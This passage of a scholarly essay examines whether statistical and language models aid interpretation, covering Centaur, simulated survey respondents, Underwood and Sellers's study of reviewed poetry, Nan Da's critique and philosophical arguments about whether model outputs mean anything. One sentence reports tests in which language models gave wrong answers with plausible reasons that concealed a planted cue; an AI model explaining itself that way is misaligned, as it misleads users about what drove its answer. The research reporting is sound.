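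Binz and colleagues gave another language model, DeepSeek-R1, transcripts of an experiment in which participants chose between two products. Four experts had rated each product as good or bad, and some experts were more reliable than others. One explanation the model gave was that people choose the product with more good ratings, and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. The researchers turned this into a precise theory, which described people's choices better than the three theories in the original study, but much worse than Centaur.

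The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the new theory did not. In each case, the person had chosen the product with fewer good ratings but a recommendation from a more reliable expert. Suppose the best expert recommends one kettle and the two worst recommend another. The theory predicts that everyone will choose the second kettle because it has more recommendations, but some people trusted the best expert. So the researchers replaced the strict order of the two rules with a weighted mixture. The revised theory matched Centaur's accuracy and is simple enough for people to understand.

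This is a good use of a model that nobody can follow, because researchers no longer need the model once they have the theory. But Binz and colleagues found the gap and measured the improvement on the same people's choices, so by Watts's standard they should now test the theory on other people. A predictive model also gives only a lower bound on how predictable behaviour is, since a better model might predict it more accurately. The narrow range of scores among the 160 Fragile Families teams could likewise suggest that they had nearly reached the limit of what those data can predict, but a better model might show otherwise.

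### Surveying people who do not exist

Some researchers use language models in place of people. To survey a district, they might describe a thousand imaginary residents, one at a time, and have the model answer as each of them. This is cheaper than interviewing real residents, and it sometimes works. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) reports that GPT-4 often predicted the direction and relative size of effects in social science experiments better than human experts did, including in unpublished studies.

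Madden's main objection is that a thousand answers from a language model are not a sample of a thousand people. When a pollster interviews more residents, her margin of error shrinks because she has learned more about the district. When a researcher draws more answers from a model, the usual formulas also give a smaller margin of error, but she has learned more about the model, and that margin does not measure how far the model's answers are from the residents'.

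Researchers have also found that the models' answers vary too little and, on questions of fact, cluster closer to the truth than people's answers do. If a model generates residents one after another, with the earlier ones still in its context, its predictions can drift, and the two-hundredth resident may depend on the order of the earlier ones. These tests used models from several years ago, and newer ones may do better. Madden's main objection would apply even to a much better model until someone checked the model against real people.

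The most successful simulated respondents covered in Madden's survey were modelled on real people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built each of theirs from a long interview with one person. On a standard survey, the simulated respondents' answers matched those of the people they were modelled on almost as closely as those people's own answers matched when they took it twice. Madden recommends using simulated respondents to test questionnaires and to decide whom to interview, while keeping human answers as the standard.

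### Reasons

The third of the five conditions for understanding is that an account makes a person's acts intelligible by giving their reasons. Centaur outputs a probability for each button, not a reason for pressing it. In the kettle experiment, "the best expert recommended it" is a reason for choosing a kettle, and a psychologist can see why someone would act on it. She found this reason with the help of Centaur's predictions, but she had to look at the choices herself and ask what could have counted in favour of them.

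The experiments in Psych-101 also make it unusually easy to identify what people are trying to do. An experimenter who pays people for points has already set their goal, or at least the goal she wants them to have. The historian of the riot has to find out what the man outside the police station was trying to do, and she could not learn this even from ten million choices between gambling machines.

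A simulated respondent seems to offer more, since a language model answering as the man with the stone can give any number of reasons, such as the brother, the neighbours or the police. Such a man might have these reasons, and a historian could reasonably start from them. For Weber they would be plausible hypotheses, and she would still need the letter, the neighbours and the man himself to learn which of them he acted on.

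Prediction helps her with that last question. If she thinks he threw the stone for his brother, she should expect him to stay at home during the next riot once his brother is free. If she thinks he was afraid of what the neighbours would say, she should expect him to come. This is the kind of test Watts asks for, and she could not have devised it without seeing how each reason would have looked to the man. If he comes after all, she may have been wrong about the first stone, or he may have found a new reason to throw a second, and she will have to ask him which.

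## What do statistical models of texts add to interpretation?

A historian can't ask a magazine editor of 1850 why he ignored a book of poems, and editors seldom wrote down their reasons. But the books survive, as do records of which ones the magazines reviewed, and some literary historians now use statistics to look for a connection between a book's text and whether it was reviewed. This is a form of distant reading, the study of hundreds or thousands of books at once through features that a computer can count. The literary scholar Franco Moretti introduced the term in 2000, when he was urging his colleagues to pay attention to the great mass of forgotten books.

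In *Distant Horizons* (2019), the American literary historian Ted Underwood recalls that scholars in the 1970s reported on sentence lengths and on Jonathan Swift's favourite words. The critic Stanley Fish objected that proving Swift uses many connectives does not tell us what that means. Underwood agrees, and thinks that recent progress owes more to a new starting point than to faster computers. Scholars now begin with something readers did, such as calling a book a detective novel or choosing to review it, and ask how it relates to the words in the books.

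### Which poets did the magazines review?

In *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige*, Underwood and Sellers (2016) test the familiar story that elite literary culture split off from the rest in the late nineteenth century. If it did, it should have become steadily easier to tell from a book's words alone whether a selective magazine had reviewed it.

They chose fourteen periodicals that were selective about what they reviewed, such as the *Atlantic* and the *Edinburgh Review*. They left out the influential *Athenaeum* because it reviewed so many novels that being reviewed there was no great distinction. They then collected 360 volumes of poetry, published between 1820 and 1919, that the chosen periodicals had reviewed. Hostile reviews counted, because they wanted to study what separated volumes that were noticed from those that were ignored. For comparison, they drew another 360 volumes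 at random from HathiTrust, a digital library built mainly from the collections of large American libraries, excluding authors already in the reviewed group.

They described each volume by how often it used each of the 3,200 commonest words in the collection, and ignored the order of the words. Then they used logistic regression, a standard method for turning many measurements into one probability:

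```
s = b + w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + w3200·f3200
probability that the volume was reviewed = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))
```

Here f1 is the frequency of the first word in the volume, w1 is that word's weight, and b is a constant. If s is 0, the probability is 50 per cent, and if s is 1.1, it is about 75 per cent. A program adjusts the weights until the reviewed volumes score high and the others low. To stop a model from memorising how Tennyson writes, Underwood and Sellers trained 636 almost identical models, each leaving out one author, and used each model to score only the volumes of the author it left out.

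| Who or what made the guess | Share right |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50% |
| Graduate students and professors of the period's literature, shown single pages | 64% |
| The models, for the whole century | 77.5% |
| The same, with a dividing line that rises over time | 79.2% |
| Models trained on one quarter of the century, for all of it (average) | 76.8% |

The comparison with the human readers is rough, because the models had whole volumes and the readers had only a page. Still, it shows that the difference isn't obvious from a quick read.

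The models recognised reviewed poetry about as accurately early in the century as late, except before 1840, when they were right only two times in three. A single list of weights separated Byron's *The Prophecy of Dante* from neglected books of 1821, and T. S. Eliot's *Prufrock* from neglected books of 1917. These results contradict the familiar textbook account of a revolution in poetry somewhere between those dates.

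To find the difference, Underwood and Sellers went back to the poems and marked the words that raised or lowered the score. "Breath", "bitter", "hollow" and "blank" raised it. "Homes", "kindness", "valour" and most uses of "we" and "our" lowered it. Christina Rossetti's "Echo", with its line "Pulse for pulse, breath for breath", scored high. George Loomis's poem for Memorial Day, about the soldiers who fought for "these homes of ours", had one of the lowest scores. In general, the magazines noticed concrete and rather dark poems, and passed over uplifting ones written on behalf of a group.

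Both reviewed and unreviewed volumes also drifted towards the reviewed style over the decades. Underwood and Sellers suggest that modernist poets who insisted on the concrete image may have been continuing a long trend instead of rejecting tradition. This conclusion needs some qualification, because the models did not take rhyme or metre into account. Free verse, which most histories of the period treat as central, could therefore have appeared suddenly without affecting the result. Underwood and Sellers acknowledge that poetry may have changed in many ways while the boundary they measured stayed the same.

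I also doubt that the boundary measures only what they call "standards". They mention that many editors picked books from publishers' lists or promoted their own publisher's books. If respectable publishers avoided patriotic verse by local clergymen, the reviewed books would differ from the rest in just this way, even if no editor chose by taste. They did check whether gender or nationality explained the accuracy. The models worked equally well for women and men, but better for American and Canadian poets (83.5 per cent) than for British and Irish ones (74.7 per cent), probably because an American library holds more obscure books from Cincinnati than from Leeds. So nationality explains some of the accuracy, but not most of it.

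### Whose detective fiction?

Underwood (2016), in *The Life Cycles of Genres*, took a similar approach to a dispute about genre. Some scholars group Agatha Christie's work with the Newgate novels, early nineteenth-century tales of famous criminals, as crime fiction. Others, including Moretti, hold that genres replace one another about once a generation. Underwood trained models to distinguish detective stories from other fiction of the same dates, and found that detective fiction had stayed more consistent than several other genres. Underwood and Bamman (2016), in *The instability of gender*, say that the boundary of detective fiction has been remarkably stable, whereas the words that distinguish male from female characters keep changing. In the mid-twentieth century, for instance, novels began to describe women as smiling and men as grinning.

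When a model correctly classifies a detective novel, a critic who thinks that genres have fixed natures could say that it has recognised one. Underwood thinks that genres are whatever groups of readers have made of them, so for him the model has learned where particular readers drew the genre's boundaries. He compares this to a bank training a model on the loans its officers approved and refused. The model will reproduce the officers' prejudices, which is a serious fault for the bank but useful to a historian who wants to study them.

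Ted Underwood uses what he calls perspectival modelling to compare how different groups of readers defined a genre. The historian trains one model on the books that one group assigned to the genre and another on the books assigned to it by a group from another time or place. She then tests each model on the other group's books. If a model does nearly as well there as on its own group's books, the two groups defined the genre in much the same way, and if it does much worse, they didn't. In one of his examples, the model estimates the probability that certain observers in 1973 would have called a book detective fiction. That estimate can be correct even if every critic today thinks those observers were mistaken.

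Underwood (2020) trained models of genre on the choices of groups ranging from Edwardian advertisers to present-day librarians. Critics often treat the nineteenth-century "scientific romance" and modern science fiction as separate traditions, partly because the names differ. The models suggested that they were more continuous than fantasy, which has one name. No single model, however, could recognise all the traditions that readers have called Gothic. In a later post, *latent spaces of culture*, Underwood (2021) recommends training many models on different slices of the past, but finds this hard to do with very large models.

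### Does this bring prediction closer to Verstehen?

Ted Underwood's statistical models of texts describe how a particular group sorted them, so one can't state the results without saying whose judgement they represent. Centaur, by contrast, was meant to predict what people in general will choose in psychological experiments. Underwood's approach fits Peter Winch's view that a concept has no right or wrong use apart from the people who use it.

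Suppose the historian of the riot finds a century of reports about broken windows. Police clerks filed them under headings such as "disorder", and the parish sexton, who dug the graves, listed some of the same incidents in a notebook headed "for the dead". She could train one model on the clerks' filing and another on the sexton's notebook, then look for the reports that the two models classify most differently. From these she would learn that the clerks and the sexton saw the same events differently, and when the difference began. She might also be surprised to find that the two models' classifications matched after 1920, and would then want to know whether some clerk had grown up in the street.

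She still would not know what a broken pane had to do with a death. If most burials took place on Tuesdays, the model might pick out the sexton's incidents by the word "Tuesday", and Weber would consider this an uninterpreted regularity, however accurate. Two groups may also choose the same books for different reasons. An Edwardian advertiser listed a novel as a scientific romance to help it sell, and a librarian shelves it where borrowers will look for it. Models of their choices could agree perfectly even though neither the advertiser nor the librarian was saying what the book meant to him.

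Underwood and Sellers could interpret the low score of "homes" because they read Loomis and recognised a kind of sentimental public verse that literary people of the time looked down on. They found no comparable reason why reviewed poems so often contain things that are blind, hollow or blank, and left the question open.

### Da's case against computational literary studies

The best-known attack on computational literary studies is Nan Z. Da's *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies* (2019), published in *Critical Inquiry*. Da examined about fourteen publications and argued that their robust results were obvious, while "what is not obvious is not robust". She traced this to a mismatch between statistical tools and literature. Jannidis (2019), in *On the perceived complexity of literature*, quotes her argument that businesses can justify drastically simplifying language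 but literary scholars cannot.

Da's reanalysis of two articles by Hoyt Long and Richard Jean So illustrates the kind of fault she meant. In one article, they built a model with thirteen features to recognise stream of consciousness, the narrative style that follows a character's passing thoughts. The most useful feature was the number of different words divided by the total number. (For "Pulse for pulse, breath for breath" it is 3 divided by 6, or 0.5.) When Da removed very common words using a different list from theirs, this feature no longer distinguished stream of consciousness from the other passages. In the other article, they trained a model to tell English-language haiku from other poems. Da gave it translated Chinese couplets, and it classified them as haiku.

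Critical Inquiry then held an online discussion, *Computational Literary Studies* (2019). Long and So answered that the features in their model work in combination, so Da should have changed one, retrained the model and measured the loss in accuracy. Da replied that if most of a piano's sound comes from one key, she may test that key. Long and So have the stronger argument, because a model's other features can often make up for a weak one, and only retraining would show whether theirs could. Da said she needed more time to do the retraining responsibly.

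Whether Da's test counts against Long and So's haiku model depends on what they were claiming. The model was trained to separate haiku from other English poems of the time, so it learned a contrast within that setting, and the Chinese couplets Da used lie outside it. The test is therefore unfair to a perspectival reading, on which the model captures only that contrast, but it does refute the claim that the model can recognise haiku in general.

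Da also had to withdraw some charges. She had accused Underwood of comparing detective stories with a single mixed bag of fiction from all dates, but admitted that he had matched them by date, as he said. She apologised for attributing to two Shakespeare scholars a claim they had not made, and corrected a sentence that misstated what a significance test assumes. Schmidt (2019), in *A computational critique of a computational critique of computational critique*, found faults in Da's computations as well. Andrew Piper complained that she had never explained how she picked her examples. All fourteen of them failed. Psychologists testing the reliability of their field, by contrast, took a hundred studies from three journals in one year. Underwood (2020), in *Critical Response II. The Theoretical Divide Driving Debates about Computation*, counts only one of the eight scholars in the forum as persuaded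 by her quantitative argument, but this is weak evidence against her because most of them do this kind of work.

Da's errors don't refute her dilemma, but some results are exceptions to it. The study of reviewed poetry is robust by the usual tests, and the researchers had predicted the opposite result. The study's conclusion may sound obvious in hindsight, but so did both Lazarsfeld's findings about soldiers and their opposites. Katherine Bode, who shares some of Da's worries, offered another case in the forum. Scholars had believed that nineteenth-century Australian fiction left out Aboriginal people. Bode studied about 10,000 novels and novellas from digitised newspapers and found Aboriginal characters in many of them.

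Da's better argument is about meaning. She said that Underwood could not refute Moretti's theory of generations, because Moretti was talking about genres and Underwood had measured whether some 10,000 common words stayed consistent. The same objection applies to "standards" in the poetry study. A robust measurement can still measure something other than the concept in question, which is Sullivan's link uncertainty applied to literature. Underwood can rightly reply that readers' own labels supply part of the link, but the labels don't show that vocabulary is what the readers cared about.

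Da was also right to worry about topic models, which sort a collection's words into groups that tend to occur together. She found that removing one document in a hundred changed the groups. Underwood answered that everybody in the field knows this and uses such models only to explore. That is a good defence of treating the results as hints, but a weak defence of drawing conclusions from them. He agreed that it would have been useful for Da to explain how scholars should report uncertainty when they explore. In her printed reply, Da complained that work that borrows from several disciplines escapes the judgement of all of them.

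### Choosing what to count

In a later article, Bode argues that both sides in this dispute mistakenly treat computation as something separate from literature that scholars either apply to it or keep away from it. Many scholars in the digital humanities make the related point that putting a text into a form a computer can process already involves interpreting it.

Underwood and Sellers made several such decisions in their poetry study. They counted a hostile review as a distinction, let a large library's holdings stand for ordinary poetry, and turned each volume into a vector, a list of numbers in a fixed order, here one frequency for each word. Two poems with the same words in a different order have the same vector. Rossetti's "Echo" ends by repeating the words "long ago", which Underwood and Sellers found beautiful, but the repetition hardly changed the score.

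Researchers make choices when they model texts statistically, but those choices don't guarantee the results they want. Underwood and Sellers chose the question, the labels and the words, and still got an answer they had not expected. Critics should be able to dispute such choices as they would dispute a reading, which they can do only if somebody has written the choices down.

A historian of science can use a language model to trace how the meaning of "energy" changed. The model gives each occurrence of the word its own vector, based on the words around it, and she can check whether these vectors shift over the decades. Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich (2025), in *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science*, welcome such uses but point out that she still makes interpretive choices, though different ones. Instead of first defining categories and cleaning her data,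 she chooses a model, and with it the texts its makers trained it on, and then words the instructions. A model trained mostly on recent writing may flatten older meanings, though she can reduce the problem by training it further on texts from her period. The models that are easiest to inspect and adapt take some technical skill, while those that anyone can use in plain English mostly belong to companies that disclose little about them. Simons and colleagues conclude that historians should build their own tests and use the models to support interpretation, not replace it.

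Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, calls language models "hermeneutic instruments" because they influence what a researcher finds salient or plausible in a text. The evidence comes from several earlier studies. In one, researchers asked models to complete Arabic sentences about food, drink or people's names, and even the models adapted for Arabic favoured Western answers. Zaghouani calls a model's training data a distorted counterpart of the history that Gadamer's interpreter brings to a text, since it consists of statistics and not of anyone's experience. Gadamer's reader could also revise her expectations when a sentence didn't fit them, but a researcher who sees only the model's results never reads that sentence.

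Suppose the historian has 1,000 reports of broken windows, too many to read closely, and asks a language model to mark those that concern the funeral custom. The model finds 100 of the 200 that do and makes no other mistakes. It classifies 90 per cent of the reports correctly, but she would conclude that the custom accounts for a tenth of the broken windows when it accounts for a fifth. If the missed reports are mostly old ones, in which people wrote "for the departed" or named only the house, she would also conclude that the custom had been spreading, when it may not have changed.

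Zaghouani cites statistical work showing that errors of this kind can bias whatever researchers calculate from the labels. One remedy is to have people label a random sample and use it to correct the rest. For interpretive work, Zaghouani also wants several people who know the language and culture to label the same texts independently, so that researchers can see how far human readers agree before comparing a model with them.

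### When the reader can't follow the middle step

At their best, distant readers follow Ricoeur's recommendation to move from a guess through analysis and back to the text. Mark Algee-Hewitt told the *Critical Inquiry* forum about a 2010 talk in which he argued from close readings that each part of James Thomson's poem *The Seasons* gives readers an aesthetic experience and then teaches them to interpret it. The audience was mildly pleased. Six months later he made the same argument with a graph showing that his readings rested on a pattern of repeated language, and some listeners were furious. He said the pattern had led him to the reading, so hiding it would have been dishonest even if the reading had convinced people without the graph. The pattern also let him connect the poem with others of its century, he said.

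Readers can inspect every part of Lévi-Strauss's columns, which Ricoeur had in mind, and a reader who disagrees about Jocasta's suicide can move its card to another column. The 3,200 weights in Underwood and Sellers's model are harder to take in, and Underwood and Sellers warn against making much of any single weight, because the words' effects depend on one another. But a patient reader could work out the score of "Echo" by hand, see from the marked words roughly why it is high, and then reread the poem and disagree.

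With a language model's vectors, the historian has no card to move and no word to point to. She can see that the model placed two reports close together, but none of the numbers stands for grief or for windows. She can use the result to choose which reports to read next, and it may be valuable in the way a librarian's suggestion is. For Ricoeur, though, the analysis was supposed to show the reader how the text is put together so that she saw things in it she had missed, and here she still has to do all of that herself.

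She can get some of it back by experiment, for example by changing "burial" to "wedding" in a report and checking whether the model still marks the report. Asking the model to explain itself is less reliable. Zaghouani describes tests in which researchers planted a misleading cue in a question, and language models gave the wrong answer with plausible reasons that never mentioned the cue. Experiments like the one with "burial" show what the model's sorting depends on. To learn why people on a street that had lost someone would break a window, the historian has to read the reports, including some that the model left out.

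## Can a language model's reading of a text count as an interpretation?

The historian can also give a language model the letter the man wrote to his brother in prison and ask what "They got your regards on Friday" means. The model may well answer that the brother probably sent no regards, that people who write to prisoners expect guards to read their letters, and that the man is reporting an act of revenge. Dilthey's interpreter, who tried wider contexts before guessing at anyone's psychology, would have worked in much the same way. We would readily call this answer an interpretation if a student had written it. Some researchers have tested how well models interpret texts, but several philosophers argue that no test result could make a model an interpreter.

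### Counting parts and people

Dörpinghaus and Tiemann (2025), in *Do LLMs dream of antique hermeneutics?*, asked whether language models can apply the methods of interpretation that theologians, philosophers, sociologists and literary scholars use. Their texts were Schiller's "Ode to Joy", part of Kant's essay on Enlightenment, a passage from the Acts of the Apostles that tells three stories, and the greeting "Good evening, ladies and gentlemen". They expected a competent interpreter to infer a speaker, several listeners, an evening, and a likely place, such as a theatre or a television studio, from the greeting alone.

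They gave each text ten times to four models and asked for its units of meaning and the people who act in it. They reasoned that a model with a method should answer much the same way every time, and that different models should roughly agree. The table shows the lowest and highest number of units each model found:

| Text | Llama 3 | GPT-4 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiller, German | 9–22 | 24–27 | 7–83 | 13–65 |
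| Acts, German | 6–8 | 21–22 | 6–14 | 8–24 |
| Acts, English | 8–24 | 7–10 | 5–6 | 18–19 |
| Kant, German | 5–6 | 6–7 | 4–13 | 8–27 |
| Kant, English | 4–28 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 17–20 |
| Greeting, German | 1–2 | 1 | 1–2 | 1 |

Dörpinghaus and Tiemann concluded that the models follow no coherent method. Qwen's results for Schiller support them. It divided the poem into 7 parts in one run and 83 in another, and a critic who did that would have no settled view of how the poem is built. Their complaint that nobody can reproduce the results applies less to GPT-4, which divided each text in nearly the same way from run to run, though it found about twice as many parts in Acts when the text was in German.

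Repeatability is also a poor measure of interpretation. Mistral counted thirteen people in the English version of Acts in all ten runs, while Qwen counted nine in all ten. The right number depends on whether crowds or the Holy Spirit count. A theologian and a novelist might disagree about that, and each could give reasons. The experiment recorded only the numbers, not the reasons, so it can't show whether a model had a defensible way of counting. It does show some plain mistakes, such as Mistral never finding anybody in "Good evening, ladies and gentlemen".

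### Testing models on literary theory

*Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models* (Pichler and Pagel 2026) came closer to testing how models read. It turned one claim from each of three theories into questions with right answers. For Davidson, who explained meaning through the conditions under which sentences are true, the model had to say whether a statement was true according to a newspaper article. The second theory came from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a statement may be true in a story because the story says so, because it is true in our world, or because people believed it when the author was writing. The third came from the German critic Wolfgang Iser, whose idea of a gap is a connection that the text leaves out and the reader has to make.

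One of their two stories was Wolfgang Borchert's "Das Brot" ("The Bread"). An old woman finds her husband in the kitchen at night, where he has secretly cut himself some bread although they have very little. He says he heard a noise, and she pretends to believe him. We learn from the text that he is lying. We can also assume that he has a heart, although the text doesn't mention it. Whether he realises that she has seen through him is a good candidate for a gap.

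Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3 Next, Ministral 14B and a version of Google's Gemini Flash labelled the statements. Pichler and Pagel scored the models on a scale that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score. On the true-or-false questions, Gemini, the best of the four, scored between 0.84 and 1.00, depending on the text and the principle. When it also had to recognise gaps, it scored 0.75 on one story and 0.78 on the other.

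Explaining the theory to the models usually lowered their scores. On Lewis's principles, the average score for Borchert's story fell from 0.83 to 0.66. The average also fell on the Davidson task, from 0.83 to 0.78. Pichler and Pagel report that theory helped there, but this is true only of the best single result. The effect also varied widely between models. When the instructions explained Iser's gaps, Gemini's score on Borchert's story rose from 0.64 to 0.78, while Claude's fell from 0.37 to zero. Random guessing would score above zero, so Claude may have answered in a form that the scoring did not recognise.

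Pichler and Pagel acknowledge that such tests can't tell whether a model follows a theory or merely gives answers that match it. Their method is also limited as a test of interpretation because they kept only statements whose label they agreed on. This makes sense if each question needs a right answer, but it removes the cases readers would argue about.

Both experiments used older models, from 2023 and 2024 in the first and mostly from 2025 in the second. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what language models can do. A newer test suggests that some difficulties persist. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster and McGillivray (2026) gave 17 models 236 open questions written by experts in linguistics and literary studies. Models trained only to predict text did badly, and those with further training did much better, especially on logical relations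 between statements. Even the strongest struggled with ambiguity, literary style, reference and questions that rest on a misleading assumption.

### Words that nobody meant

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words mean something only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions. If they are right, the model's paragraph about the letter would be meaningless, and so would not be an interpretation, however well the model scored.

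Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a speaker, Sita, who mistakes something in the window for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and understands her accordingly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most of us would still call what she said false, so her intention must have settled what "bat" meant. They extend this to all words, because the same string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and a speaker has to be using the conventions of one of them. The intentions can be simple, and a child can have them without being able to describe them. But a language model learns only which token, a short string of characters, is likely to come next, so they say that if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens.

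Part of this case rests on a mistake about how the models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word refers to the animal or the equipment, but that is true only of the first step. Later layers adjust the vector to the surrounding words, which is why historians can use such vectors to trace changes of meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a vector is still not an intention, even if it changes with context.

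The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen have a different objection. A student who has read only one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still use his name to talk about him, because she picked it up from people who used it that way. They argue that a model picks up its words from the same community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he is no longer using it to talk about the emperor, so a speaker must intend to use a name as others do. But the example is compatible with speakers following the shared use by default and leaving it only by a special decision.

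Literary critics had this argument long before there were language models. In "Against Theory" (1982), Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined waves that leave a poem by Wordsworth on the sand. In *Action/intention/interpretation/ambition*, Michaels restates their point that to see the marks as a poem, or even as letters, is already to see them as somebody's writing. Bewes, in *What if?*, observes that nearly everything Michaels has written since contains some version of this claim. Underwood, in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* (2023), distinguishes it from the better-known complaint that language models are "stochastic parrots". Those who make that complaint think intention must ground the meaning of words, whereas Knapp and Michaels think meaning and intention are the same thing.

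If a text means only what its author intended, as Knapp and Michaels hold, one can quickly conclude that a model's output means nothing. Gadamer and Ricoeur rejected that view of texts. If they are right, a model's lack of intention is not enough to show that its output means nothing, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a further premise, that somebody must at least once have meant something by the words. This premise is plausible, because the laws, poems and myths that Gadamer and Ricoeur discussed all came from people who meant something by them, even if later readers found more. But a model's sentences also differ from marks left by waves, because the model learned to write them from sentences that people meant.

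Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider a comparison with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning even though the copier intends nothing, but only because it preserves what Carson wrote. A language model doesn't preserve its sources in this way. Its output falls somewhere between the wave and the photocopy, and neither comparison seems able to decide the question.

### The text and the situation around it

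Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, focuses more on the information available to a model than on what it intends. He calls the text around a word its co-text. Context also includes the situation in which people use the word, what they are doing together and what they already know. "This is a very insightful paper" may be praise or sarcasm, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. A language model has only co-text. In Durt's view it is like a person who knows no Chinese and learns every relation between the characters in a Chinese book. Winch made a similar remark about statistics and Chinese in 1958. A child, by contrast, can learn "cat" from a single cat, because she is already familiar with animals and with being spoken to.

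Durt thinks models can still be useful to interpreters. The patterns in people's writing come from using words in real situations, so co-text can make up for much of the missing context. He thinks the question is how much. For the letter, it can probably make up for a good deal, because novels and memoirs describe how people write to prisoners. For the broken windows, it can make up for less, because the neighbours had never put their idea into words before the historian asked them, and until then a model could only have guessed at it.

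He also claims that sensors and motors would make no fundamental difference, because they would only give the model more data that relates to other data. But this argument would count against people too, since one could say the same of the signals that travel from the eyes to the brain. The model may differ from the neighbours because it has no life on that street, rather than because it lacks another source of data.

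### Nobody to answer for the reading

Razeghi (2026), a critic who follows Gadamer, argues in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* that only people who belong to a tradition, and whom others can hold to account, understand a text in the hermeneutic sense. On this view, a model produces "candidate readings", which become interpretations when somebody takes them up. Gadamer's example of a judge shows why accountability might matter. A judge who rules that years of solitary confinement are cruel has to give reasons that a higher court may reject, and other people will live under her ruling. A model that writes the same sentences has not decided anything. In some traditions, interpretation requires more than membership and accountability. Dörpinghaus and Tiemann point out that Luther and Zwingli gave the Holy Spirit a part in interpreting scripture.

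Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) gives the argument its most general form, using the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that to assert something is to take on a commitment. Others can ask for reasons, and a speaker who has none loses standing. Fenoglio holds that when people use a language model, however capable, they alone judge whether its output is correct and answer for the consequences, because what matters is the model's position in a practice, not its behaviour. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

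The argument is strong on who is responsible for a reading, but weaker on whether something is a reading at all. Suppose the historian finds a pencilled note in the margin of the sexton's notebook that reads "not for the dead, for luck". Nobody knows who wrote it, and nobody will ever answer for it. She will still treat it as an interpretation of the custom and look for evidence for and against it. Fenoglio could rightly reply that the writer was once a person whom others could have challenged, but nothing the historian does with the note depends on that.

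### What goes on inside the models

Other philosophers look for understanding in a model's internal workings. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a pattern of activity that researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, to descriptions that don't name it, and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the pattern, the model's answers mentioned the bridge whatever people asked, including which food at McDonald's has the most calories. This showed that the pattern affects the model's output, whereas with the planetary networks, researchers could read the force off the internal values without knowing whether the network used it.

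Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding in models: forming a concept, such as that of a bridge, connecting concepts into facts about the world, and finding a principle behind many facts. They see a sign of the third kind in networks that first memorise their examples and, after much more training, suddenly begin to solve new ones while their internal workings become simpler. They borrow from Wittgenstein the idea of a kind of understanding that consists in seeing connections, but say that models' understanding remains radically different from that of humans.

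Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a speaker's unspoken beliefs consist of internal units that correspond to things in the world, and that her intentions lie in how these units lead to what she says. A pattern inside Claude that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge is a problem for them, because it also changes what the model writes and so fits much of their description. The pattern is weaker evidence of *Verstehen*, since someone can recognise the bridge in any photograph without knowing what it means to the people of San Francisco.

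Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, try to get past the question of whether models understand. They say that generative AI systems "do" interpretation, though not as people do, and ask how well the systems do it. They name three difficulties that any interpreter faces. Meaning depends on a situation, so a reader of *Huckleberry Finn* today relates to the book differently from its first readers. Several readings can be valid at once. Readings can also conflict, which may be a strength in a poem. Co-author Mercedes Bunz stresses the difference from human meaning more strongly in *on the calculation of meaning or doing words without things* (2026), which holds that a model's calculated meaning has a fundamentally different place in our world, even where it looks the same on the surface.

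Some of the parallels Kommers and colleagues draw are loose. They find the hermeneutic circle in the mechanism by which a language model repeatedly adjusts its representation of each word to the whole passage and of the passage to its words. This covers the movement between part and whole, but in Gadamer's version the reader also revises the expectations she brought to the text, whereas a model's weights do not change while it processes a text. Kommers and colleagues also find a plurality of interpretations in the probabilities a model gives to several possible next words, but choosing between "gloomy" and "dark" seldom means choosing between two readings of a poem.

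Their proposals for testing are more useful. They recommend that tests run over several exchanges, include the people who use the system, and examine whether an answer suits its cultural setting. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) proposes a similar plan for literature. Scholars would set questions such as why a passage is ironic, collect several good human answers and leave room for more. They would also compare how a model performs with the passage alone, with the whole work, and with sources it can look up, which would help to answer Durt's question about how much co-text can replace. By these standards, Dörpinghaus and Tiemann's models were not at fault simply for dividing the ode differently, but the researchers would have had to ask them for the grounds for their divisions.

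### Does the reader understand more?

Nearly all of these arguments concern whether the model understands the letter. The historian may care more about whether the model's answer helps her understand it better. The two questions can have different answers, because a colleague might understand the letter perfectly and explain it so badly that the historian learns nothing.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a language model's answer means nothing, but they agree that a reader can learn from it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant leaves a trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. Someone who finds the trail can read it as if an English speaker had written it, and so give it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning". If a chatbot mentions bats in answer to a question about flying mammals, we are right to take "bats" to mean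 the animals, because the answer is relevant and likely to teach us something only if we read it that way.

The fourth of the five conditions for understanding is that an account gives the meaning of an act, text or practice in its context. The model's answer does this when it claims that on this street and between these brothers "regards" stands for revenge. The claim can be true even if the model doesn't know the street, but the historian needs to know the street to find out. She can ask the neighbours whether other people use the phrase this way, and check whether the man used it in earlier letters. If the claim holds up, she understands the letter better. It doesn't matter that she got the idea from a model, just as it didn't matter to Hempel whether historians found their hypotheses by empathy.

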